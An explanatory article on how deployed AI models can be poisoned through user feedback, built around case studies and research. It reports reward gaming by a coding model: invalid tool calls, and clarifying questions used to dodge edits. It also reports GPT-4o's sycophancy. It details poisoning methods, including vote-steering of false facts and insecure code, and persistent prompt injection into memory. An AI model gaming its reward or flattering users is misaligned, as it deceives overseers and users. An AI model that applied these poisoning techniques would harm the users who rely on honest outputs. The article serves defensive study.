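# Poisoning AI models through user conversations, and testing what they learn before giving it tools

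## What does it mean for a deployed model to learn from its users?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The weights usually stay the same between releases, however many people talk to the model. Some operators, however, feed what users write, accept, correct or upvote back into the system while it is in service. This can make the system more useful, but it also exposes it to poisoning, in which someone deliberately supplies data to teach the system behaviour its operator does not want. The attacker may need only an ordinary user account.

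### Frozen models and changing ones

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how a frozen model differs from one that learns in service. If CodeBot is frozen, its developer fixes the weights after training, tests the model and releases it. Users work with that same model for months, until the developer gathers feedback and trains and tests a second version. If CodeBot learns in service, its weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. By month six, it is no longer the model that was tested before launch, so the Initiative argues that safety evaluations of such systems expire.

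The big commercial chatbots have mostly run on fixed weights. Transformer's January 2026 news article *Teaching AI to learn* reports that praising a model in a chat does not change its weights, and that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading notes from a separate database. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), still describes deployed language models as largely static.

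Users of a frozen model can still influence it later, when its developer trains it further on batches of their conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Someone who has opted out can still send a whole conversation to training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes similar routes for Claude, through chats that users have agreed to share and material they submit with the feedback buttons.

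Online learning means updating a system from use while it is deployed, continuously or in frequent batches. It shortens the delay between a user's action and its effect on the model, which leaves less time to check what the system has learned. The recommendation-type system in *Sona Technical Report* (2026) sends an updated model to its live servers every ten minutes. Half of all user actions affect the live model within 45 minutes, and 99% do within an hour. Cursor, a code editor, has run a training loop that takes about five hours.

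The raw material is often thin. Developers call it preference feedback: users' signals about an answer, such as an upvote, a correction or an accepted edit. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a reproduction of Cursor's method, an editor plug-in reports success when the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and failure when ten seconds pass without it. Preference tuning then makes answers that users rated well more likely and answers they rated badly less likely. RLinf's design also compares the new model with the old one on live users before a wider release. (For its actual experiment, RLinf had another language model score the suggestions, for want of enough real programmers.)

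Commercial interest in learning from use is growing. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups whose business depends on some form of it. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, which sells automatic retraining on customers' usage data, has raised $45 million. However, much of this activity leaves the main model's weights unchanged and stores what is learned elsewhere.

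### Where a lesson can sit

What a model learns from a user can be stored in the weights of the main model, in an auxiliary model that helps to train or police the main one, or in text that the system saves and rereads later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) instead distinguishes model, memory, tools and workflow, but the tools and workflows that an agent writes for itself are mostly text or code.

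| Where the lesson sits | Whom a change affects | How soon | How easily an operator can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the main model | Everyone whom that copy serves | Minutes to months, depending on the training loop | Poorly: only by testing behaviour or with immature tools for reading weights |
| Auxiliary model | Everyone whom the main model serves, indirectly | A classifier acts once switched on; a reward model acts through the next training run | Somewhat: the operator can check its scores on known examples |
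| Memories and skills | One user, or everyone who shares the store | The next time the system retrieves the text | Well: a person can read it, though not always see what it will do |

A change to shared weights affects people who never gave feedback. An operator can limit who is affected by training a small add-on to the weights for a single customer, but what the model learned is no easier to read there. No single number among the billions represents "recommend this product". The operator can delete a harmful saved document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes. The usual remedy is rollback to a checkpoint (an earlier saved version of the weights), which discards the good lessons learned since then along with the bad one. The model's habit of refusing dangerous requests also depends on these weights,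 so further learning can weaken it without anyone intending it.

Auxiliary models get less attention, though what they learn from users can affect a chatbot just as much. The main kinds are the safety classifier, which labels messages as harmful or harmless, and the reward model, which scores answers during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta from the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Users did so for about one message in a thousand. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a small model to predict whether an answer would receive one. They then used this model, along with two others that graded helpfulness and safety, to train a much larger chatbot. When they gave the heart predictions the heaviest weighting they tried, hearts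 rose by 28% in a live test.

The grader also sometimes marked down valid refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one. This bias arose without any attack. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in and relied on the separate safety grader to counteract the bias. They also found that the heart model's scores tracked the real change in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95), and they recommend using it, with other checks, to decide which versions to release. An attacker who manipulated this one small model would therefore affect both the chatbot's training and one of the checks used to decide its release.

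Safety classifiers can learn from users too. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, presumably including such classifiers. A classifier that learned the wrong thing would allow harmful requests or block harmless ones, without any change to the main model's weights.

The quickest way for a deployed model to learn something is to save it as text. A memory is text or a record that an assistant stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. A skill is a saved procedure, in text or code, that an agent wrote from past tasks and can reuse. Neither needs any training. Gradient Flow calls this kind of learning comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. That is fair, but the same readable sentence can have very different effects depending on where the system keeps it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an instruction to choose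 the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. On a web page, it is a stranger's claim. In long-term memory it becomes a personal preference, in a skill it becomes a rule for many tasks, and in a template for tool commands it can cause the system to spend money.

Skills are also harder to check than memories because many of them include code that runs. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a self-made tool consists of a description, executable code and a protocol for calling it. A reviewer who reads only the description can miss what the code does.

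Lessons can move between these places. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the system extracts lessons from records of use, trains them into the weights, redeploys the model and starts again with the new records. After training, a lesson that a person could earlier have read and deleted may be part of the model.

### One conversation in OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. In March 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues published *OpenClaw-RL*, which describes a way to train the model behind it from ordinary conversation using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The paper explains the training loop in enough detail to follow a single exchange through it.

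Suppose a teacher asks the agent to comment on a pupil's homework, and the agent does so without opening the file. The teacher replies, "you should have checked the file first". That reply is sent to the server with the next request, and another language model, the judge, reads it alongside the agent's answer.

The judge gives the answer a mark of +1, −1 or 0, which Wang and colleagues call the evaluative signal. Here the mark is −1, because the judge's instructions count any request for a correction as negative. If the judge finds a usable correction in the reply, it also writes a short hint, called the directive signal, perhaps "read the named file before commenting on it". A reply such as "thanks, looks good" would produce a mark but no hint, and an ambiguous change of subject might produce neither.

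The mark applies to the answer as a whole: +1 makes all of it more likely in future and −1 makes all of it less likely. The hint works at a finer grain, on tokens, the words and pieces of words from which a model builds its text. The server adds the hint to the teacher's original request and calculates how probable each candidate token would have been if the model had seen the hint beforehand. For a token v, the gap is

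Δ(v) = log p(v | request + hint) − log p(v | request).

Training makes the token more likely even without the hint when the gap is positive, and less likely when the gap is negative. The model learns to answer as though somebody had already corrected it. By default, the two signals count equally.

Hints can destabilise training, so Wang and colleagues limit their effect in two ways. They cap the gap at 1 in either direction, so a shift in probability of more than about 2.7 times counts as a shift of 2.7 times. The judge also drafts several hints, and the server uses the one that best preserves the model's own list of most likely tokens. Both measures are meant to keep training stable, and a clear, well-phrased malicious hint could satisfy them.

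A training round begins after 16 samples. The server keeps answering requests with the old weights until the round ends, then swaps in the new ones, so the next person to open a session gets the changed model.

In the main experiment, three simulated users shared one small model: a student, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. On average, it took 10.3 sessions before the model began a run of three sessions in which its first answer met the user's wishes, compared with 15 when each user had a separate model. Two systems that store lessons outside the weights needed about 15 sessions whether or not users shared a model, so only the weight-based method gained much from sharing. The simulated users were cooperative and worked on school arithmetic, so these results are weak evidence of how fast a service with thousands of real customers would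 change.

The student wanted help with homework that would not look machine-written, and the model learned to drop the bold type and numbered lists. A school might well object, but the judge decides whether an answer fulfilled the user's intent and is not instructed to consider whether that intent was acceptable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that misleading corrections or malicious instructions may poison the model if the system trains on them directly, and that real deployment would need stronger filtering.

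### Poisoning and prompt injection

An attacker could try to poison such a loop by thanking the agent for bad answers and "correcting" good ones. A more careful attacker would add a trigger, an input feature that switches on a learned behaviour that otherwise stays hidden. The trigger might be an odd phrase or the name of a company. The model would behave normally for users who never type the trigger and for testers who don't think to try it.

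Prompt injection is a different attack from poisoning, although the two can look the same from outside. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them without learning anything. The text is gone when the session ends, and the next session starts with the same weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. This makes the two attacks easy to tell apart when training and use are separate periods, but harder in online learning, where the model trains while it is in use.

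The lasting effect then depends on whether the system stores anything. If an assistant summarises the hostile email and saves the summary as a memory, the instruction comes back in later conversations as if it were established information. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a security organisation that catalogues software risks, calls this "persistent prompt injection" and cites a flaw in the coding tool Claude Code through which a routine developer workflow could plant such an instruction. The injection has then poisoned the assistant's memory, and if the operator trains on the transcript, it may also poison the model's weights.

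Injected text that survives for only one call to the model can still do lasting harm outside the system because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it can trigger a tool action that nobody can reverse.

### What tool access adds

Tool access is permission to act outside the conversation, for example to run code, send email or change files. Suppose hostile feedback has taught a model that anyone who mentions an audit is entitled to whatever they ask for. If a user asks a chatbot without tools how to answer a supposed auditor, it advises sending the full customer list, but the user may recognize that this is a mistake and not do it. If the same model has access to a mailbox and a folder of documents, the supposed auditor can write to it directly, and the model sends the list without anyone checking first. Restoring last week's checkpoint does not undo the disclosure.

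Experiments on OpenClaw suggest that stored lessons turn into actions of this kind. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), poisoning the agent's stored state raised the rate of successful attacks with every model tested, and more than tripled it even in the most resistant configuration. The agent keeps this state outside its weights, so these results do not show how easily user feedback could put the same habits into a model's weights.

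The damage requires both a bad lesson and the power to act on it, so an operator could try to keep the two apart for a while. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a system can act without affecting real users, data or networks. Here it might hold an invented customer list and a mailbox that doesn't deliver its messages. A gate is a check that a learned change must pass before it takes effect. The updated agent would meet its false auditor in the sandbox first. If it sent out the list, it would fail the gate and not get access to the real mailbox.

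## What happened when deployed systems learned from the public?

Companies have let the public train their systems for years, and four cases are publicly documented in enough detail to examine. Two were attacks, one by Twitter users who set out to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and the other by spammers who tried to retrain Gmail's filter in 2017 and 2018. The other two, involving ChatGPT in 2025 and Cursor's coding model in 2026, were accidents caused by training that rewarded the wrong thing.

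### Tay: an attack, but perhaps not a lesson

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging services. The designers wanted it to sound like a 19-year-old American. One of them, Kati London, had promised it would get smarter the more people talked to it, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* (2016). Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

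Tay has since become the stock example of a chatbot that its users corrupted. It is much less clear that they taught it anything.

Microsoft never published how the attack on Tay worked. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post two days after the launch. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", though, as Fortune (2016) noted, he did not say what the oversight was. In an earlier statement, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That could equally describe tricking a bot into saying something or teaching it to. Another statement did mention learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate".

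Much of Tay's worst output was repetition, which required no learning. If a user typed "repeat after me" and a sentence, Tay posted the sentence. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, worked out how people discovered this. Members of 4chan, an anonymous message board, started baiting Tay at 11 a.m., more or less at random and without much success. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. BuzzFeed News describes one exchange in which Tay declined to make an anti-Semitic remark and the user got around the refusal with "repeat after me".

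Sources disagree on whether Tay went on to reuse the repeated sentences in later conversations. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, says it did. Its case record, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, describes attackers using the command to skew Tay's dataset towards racist language. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post by a security blogger, argues that Tay only repeated what people told it to say. Exploring Possibility Space first said that Tay could reuse the phrases, but withdrew the claim within a day after its author searched for examples and found none. That search is weak evidence too, because the author could not see Tay's code and Microsoft was already deleting tweets.

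Some of Tay's offensive remarks were certainly not repetition. Asked in an otherwise dull conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) takes remarks like this as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. It may have been, but Microsoft had built Tay from public data before anyone on Twitter spoke to it, and a clumsy sentence generator could have produced the Gervais remark from that data alone. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and said that it loved feminism, so if users were teaching it an ideology, it was not learning it consistently.

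Microsoft had given Tay some filters for vulgarity and stock replies on a few sensitive subjects. Similar Microsoft bots in China and Japan had run without comparable trouble, which may have reassured the company more than it should have. The fault came to light because Tay's answers were public and people shared screenshots; no internal check had found it. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and it posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police before the company disconnected it again. The test environment was evidently still connected to the real account.

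Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer read the logs and traced the change to a single abusive user. After several months of other conversations the bot was much better, but it still made the occasional racist remark. This is only an anecdote from a web forum, but it is a clearer example of learning than the accounts of Tay, none of which include a log connecting what a particular person typed to what the system later said to others.

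### Gmail: attackers press the "not spam" button

The attacks on Gmail are less famous, but they are more instructive because the attackers' goal is clear. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described them in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018).

A spam filter learns to separate wanted from unwanted mail using examples, some of which come from users correcting its mistakes. If enough accounts mark one kind of spam as "not spam", the next version of the filter may learn to treat it as wanted mail and deliver it to everybody. Bursztein calls this "model skewing". Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried this by reporting massive amounts of spam as legitimate, and Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

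This is the simplest form of poisoning through feedback. The attackers needed only accounts and a button that every user has, not access to Google's systems. Their motive was money, which suggests they would keep trying as long as it might pay. Bursztein does not say how many accounts took part, how Google noticed, or whether any of the four attempts shifted the filter even briefly. The case is therefore good evidence that people will attack a system that learns from feedback, but it does not show how often they succeed.

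Bursztein recommends three precautions. The operator should ensure that a small group of users or internet addresses cannot supply a large fraction of the training data. It should compare each new classifier with the old one, for instance by running both on the same traffic while only the old one decides what happens to the mail. It should also keep a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages, and refuse to launch a classifier that gets them wrong. Nobody proposed a similar gate for AI agents until several years later. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a spammer who skewed one component still had to get past the others.

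A chatbot is harder to protect in this way because there is no agreed right answer to, for example, how warmly it should respond to someone's business plan. The filter only has to choose between two labels, and for most messages in a golden set nobody would dispute which is right.

Attackers can also use feedback to get good material punished. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. A model that learns from downvotes is vulnerable to the same attack. Bursztein concludes that designers should assume people will use any feedback mechanism to attack legitimate users and content, and should never let feedback trigger a penalty directly.

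### GPT-4o: users liked the fault

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then answered most people in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two post-mortems in 2025. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, came out on 2 May and is unusually frank about what the company knew before the release.

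OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

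Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours the candid answer. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the totals become

candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

and training now favours flattery, although the main signal still ranks the two answers correctly and still has most of the weight. The difference is tiny, but training repeats the comparison over a great many answers.

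The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed test questions before release, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems and had discussed the risk for some time. The safety evaluations that could block a release concentrated on harm a malicious user might do with the model, rather than the problem of a model being too agreeable to an unhappy user.

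OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

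OpenAI trusted its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote on the day of the second post-mortem (2025) that this was the company's biggest mistake.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later investigation for The New York Times, found that people had been sending OpenAI's leaders strange accounts of conversations with ChatGPT since March, before the update existed. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone told management that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. This warning sounds firmer than the vague feeling that testers had in OpenAI's own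 account, though in both accounts people noticed something the metrics had missed.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, about two days after the model's public release, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to reduce the damage. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours. The Decoder reports that the older version was also sycophantic, so the rollback left a milder form of the same fault.

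The A/B test failed because it relied on the same feedback as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the things such tests measure, and the new reward came from the same buttons. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-up would therefore do well on the test. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without correcting the error. This problem isn't limited to flattery, and Meta's heart-prediction model could run into it too.

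The bias came from the habits of a huge number of people, so the episode offers little evidence about what a handful of attackers could do. It shows that a feedback button can change how a model treats hundreds of millions of users, and that a fault those users like can pass every quantitative check before release. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to test some updates on volunteers first.

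### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

OpenAI had time for several rounds of checks. Cursor has much less, because it trains Composer, the coding model in its editor, on programmers' responses in a five-hour loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how and why the company does this.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns these into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then checks the new checkpoint for significant regressions using its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and the next cycle starts.

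The speed matters because feedback is most useful for training the model that received it, and after a long delay it would apply to an outdated version. Training on stale feedback also makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy enough that Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Large batches should also dilute any one user's contribution, though Jackson and colleagues do not discuss hostile users.

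In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor does not give the number of users or the margin of error. But the results come from programmers doing real work, unlike those of most experiments on learning from use.

Training also taught Composer two ways to game its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call, presumably because it looked like useless data. This meant that Composer was penalized for failing at a task but not for making an invalid call, so it began to make invalid calls on difficult tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.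 Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

The second trick was harder to spot because programmers often want a model to ask questions when a request is unclear. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. No single question looked wrong, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and then changed the reward.

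An A/B test might not have caught it. One of Cursor's measures of progress was "edits kept", and a model that attempts only safe edits could well have a larger share of them kept. The useful measure was how often the model made edits.

Jackson and colleagues accept that this sort of cheating is a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, since the model can exploit every step from data collection to reward calculation. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Real users are trying to get something done and will object when it doesn't happen, so each attempt to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. Cursor's Federico Cassano also says, in an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that the model can sometimes tell when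 it is running in a simulated environment.

This argument has some merit, particularly for code, because programmers have good reason to complain when a program doesn't run, and Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit. But Cursor's two examples support it less than one might expect. Users surely encountered the broken tool calls, but their displeasure never reached the model because the software was discarding those examples. The problem with the clarifying questions showed up in an engineer's chart, as a trend that the users answering them had no way of seeing. In both cases, Cursor's staff still had to find the fault and fix the reward.

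As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, the argument also depends on the reward capturing what users truly want. ChatGPT's users did not expose the flattery during the A/B test, because they wanted it in the short run. A poisoner breaks this condition differently, by pretending to want something harmful.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would learn from a much smaller group of people. That would probably make the model more useful to each organisation, but it would also give each employee's feedback more weight, including feedback from a disgruntled employee.

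### Has anyone poisoned a large language model this way?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of someone maliciously poisoning a large language model's weights through conversations. The closest case is Tay, an older kind of chatbot that may not have learned what its attackers typed.

Discussions of the threat still rely on other kinds of evidence. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (December 2026) cites laboratory work, including a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 tampered training documents, not chats, were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. The reading list in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* includes Tay alongside research demonstrations and malicious files on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement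 wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a protest movement whose supporters try to corrupt future models by putting misleading text and altered images online for AI companies to collect. TechRadar points out that the companies' filtering makes corrupting models this way much harder than it sounds.

Attackers have found assistants' memories easier to target than the main model's weights. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports that 31 organisations tried to plant favourable mentions of themselves in these memories. Targeting the weights is harder because developers seldom disclose which conversations they train on, so an attacker cannot easily tell whether a planted conversation will be used.

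The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack might not come to light. Tay was designed to post publicly, so its failure was visible, and GPT-4o's new manner was obvious to anyone who used it for a weekend. Learned behaviour that appeared only after a particular trigger would not attract the same attention, and an operator who discovered it would have little reason to announce it. *LLM Hypnosis* showed in the laboratory that a single user with no special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and votes.

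## How can an ordinary user change what a model tells everyone?

A user who wants a chatbot to spread a falsehood can only prompt it and rate its answers, because the chatbot writes the answers itself. Preference tuning makes a model more or less likely to repeat answers it has already given.

Suppose a user wants to teach a model the falsehood that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. No such animal exists, and a normal model will usually reply that it doesn't, however often anyone asks. The user can downvote that reply, but a downvote doesn't specify which reply the user wanted. The false answer hardly ever appears, so the user has almost nothing to upvote.

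Ordering the model to state the falsehood doesn't seem to help either. Many models will comply, much as Tay did with "repeat after me", and the user can upvote the result. But the model could already repeat sentences on request, so the vote probably teaches it little about wags.

If an operator collects only thumbs up and thumbs down, the attacker first has to get the model to give the false answer, in a way that leaves the model something to learn. Some systems don't require this step. OpenClaw-RL, for example, also learns from typed corrections, so the user's own words help steer the training.

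### Getting the model to hesitate

In *LLM Hypnosis*, first released in 2025 and later revised, Almog Hilel, Riddhi Bhagwat and three colleagues at MIT described a way for an ordinary user to change what a model tells everyone. The attacker's prompt gives the model two statements, one true and one false, and tells it to choose between them at random. The attacker upvotes the response if the model gives the false statement and downvotes it if the model gives the true one, then repeats the process many times, varying the details of the false statement.

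Each attempt gives the operator a prompt, an answer and a vote, in the same format as any other user's feedback. When the operator next tunes the model on this feedback, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement. Surprisingly, the effect can also appear when somebody else asks a plain question that mentions no random choice.

The attack depends on the model giving both answers reasonably often. In Hilel and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 gave the false one 43% of the time, and Qwen, an open model with 7 billion weights, did so 47% of the time. Zephyr, an open model of the same size, included the false statement in 68% of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it. The GPT-5 result shows that users can get a large commercial model to give both answers often, but the team could train only open models, so they couldn't test whether users' votes would then change GPT-5.

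### Why an even split teaches the most

Preference tuning usually pursues some version of this goal:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(new model ‖ old model).

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the rating, so the first term is the average rating of the answers. KL is a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. Hilel and colleagues mainly used KTO, which has much the same goal and trains on single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

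Take a prompt that leaves the model with two possible answers, and let p be the probability that it gives the false one. The model's choice depends on a score z, the log-odds of the false answer, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training moves z. An upvote on the false answer pushes the model to raise log p, and as z increases, log p rises at the rate 1 − p. But the attacker can cast that vote only when the false answer turns up, which happens a fraction p of the time. The average push from each attempt is therefore proportional to

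p × (1 − p).

Downvoting the true answer has the same average effect. The model gives that answer a fraction 1 − p of the time, and each downvote pushes z with strength p.

| Chance of the false answer, p | Strength of one upvote, 1 − p | Average push per attempt, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The attack works best when the model gives the false answer about half the time, because the attacker then has many false answers to upvote and each vote can still raise their probability substantially. If the model almost never gives the false answer, an upvote would be powerful, but the attacker might need a thousand attempts before casting one. A direct order to repeat a sentence has the opposite problem. The model almost always obeys, so the attacker has plenty of answers to upvote, but each vote changes very little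 because the probability has almost no room left to rise. The split doesn't have to be exactly even, and Zephyr's 68% still gives 87% of the maximum push.

The penalty for moving away from the old model does little to stop this at first. The new model starts out identical to the old one, so the penalty starts at zero and grows only as the two diverge.

The same quantity appears in research unrelated to attacks. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) studies a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, each marked right or wrong. It proves an upper bound on the learning signal that is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The bound is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and largest when it succeeds half the time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends the point to rewards of any size: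 if all the answers a model is likely to give earn nearly the same reward, training on that prompt barely changes the model. More varied rewards make a large change possible but do not guarantee it.

This explains why the model learns to favour the false answer under the attacker's contrived prompt, but not why it would also favour that answer when asked an ordinary question. Some carry-over is plausible because the same weights produce both answers, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

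### What 200 poisoned examples did

In the main experiments, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from ordinary preference data. Training took less than an hour on one specialised chip. The team then gave the model forced-choice tests, in which it had to pick between a false statement and a sound one, and open-ended tests, in which it answered freely, as it would for a real user.

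| Lesson | Forced choice before | Forced choice after | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 5% | 51%, or 65% with a stronger prompt | Back to the original answers at ordinary doses |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Back to the original answers at ordinary doses |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The stronger prompt added the question the attacker hoped other people would ask, such as "What is a wag?" Hilel and colleagues suggest this helped the model associate the false answer with the question itself as well as with the strange instructions around it.

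A model that picked between two options at random would score 50%, so the 51% score means the weaker prompt took Zephyr from firmly rejecting the animal to answering at about chance. That is a large change, but the model had not learned to treat wags as real. The 65% and 80.7% figures are better evidence that it had learned to prefer a falsehood.

The fake news included a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index. Zephyr was already choosing such stories 34% of the time, apparently because small models often guess when uncertain. The invented animal was further from Zephyr's normal output.

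The most practical of the successful attacks taught the model to write insecure code. The code fetched data from a cryptocurrency exchange without checking that the server was genuine, which would let somebody on the same network read or alter the data. A programmer could easily accept this code because it appears to work. The model wrote it in 60% of open-ended tests after only 200 poisoned examples.

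The poisoning didn't make the model noticeably worse at anything else. Its scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so an operator who checked only general ability would have had no reason to hold back the update.

### Invented facts rarely surfaced in free answers

The invented animals and fake news largely disappeared when the model could answer in its own words. Hilel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, and each time the model went back to the sort of answer it had given before the attack. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. That figure may overstate the attack's effect. GPT-4o gave each answer a score that combined outright repetition of the falsehood with subtler signs of its influence, and a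 score of 0.4 out of 1 was enough for an answer to count as poisoned.

An attacker who must supply 5,000 examples and half of all the feedback is not much like an ordinary user. This evidence suggests that a few hundred votes can influence which option a model chooses when it is given both, but seldom cause it to state a new falsehood on its own.

Hilel and colleagues suggest that the code behaved so differently because it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to override what it has learned and introduce a new idea. Insecure code of this kind is common in the public code that models learn from, so the attacker only had to make the model write it more often. If this is right, the attack is better suited to shifting a model's habits than to planting facts. Those shifts could include recommending one product over another, skipping a check or no longer refusing a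 particular kind of request.

A model can also absorb a falsehood without using it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. When asked a direct forced-choice question, the models gave the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, the planted answer guided their choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after truthful training. This wide gap between answering a test question and using the information appeared even though training on complete documents is a much stronger attack than voting.

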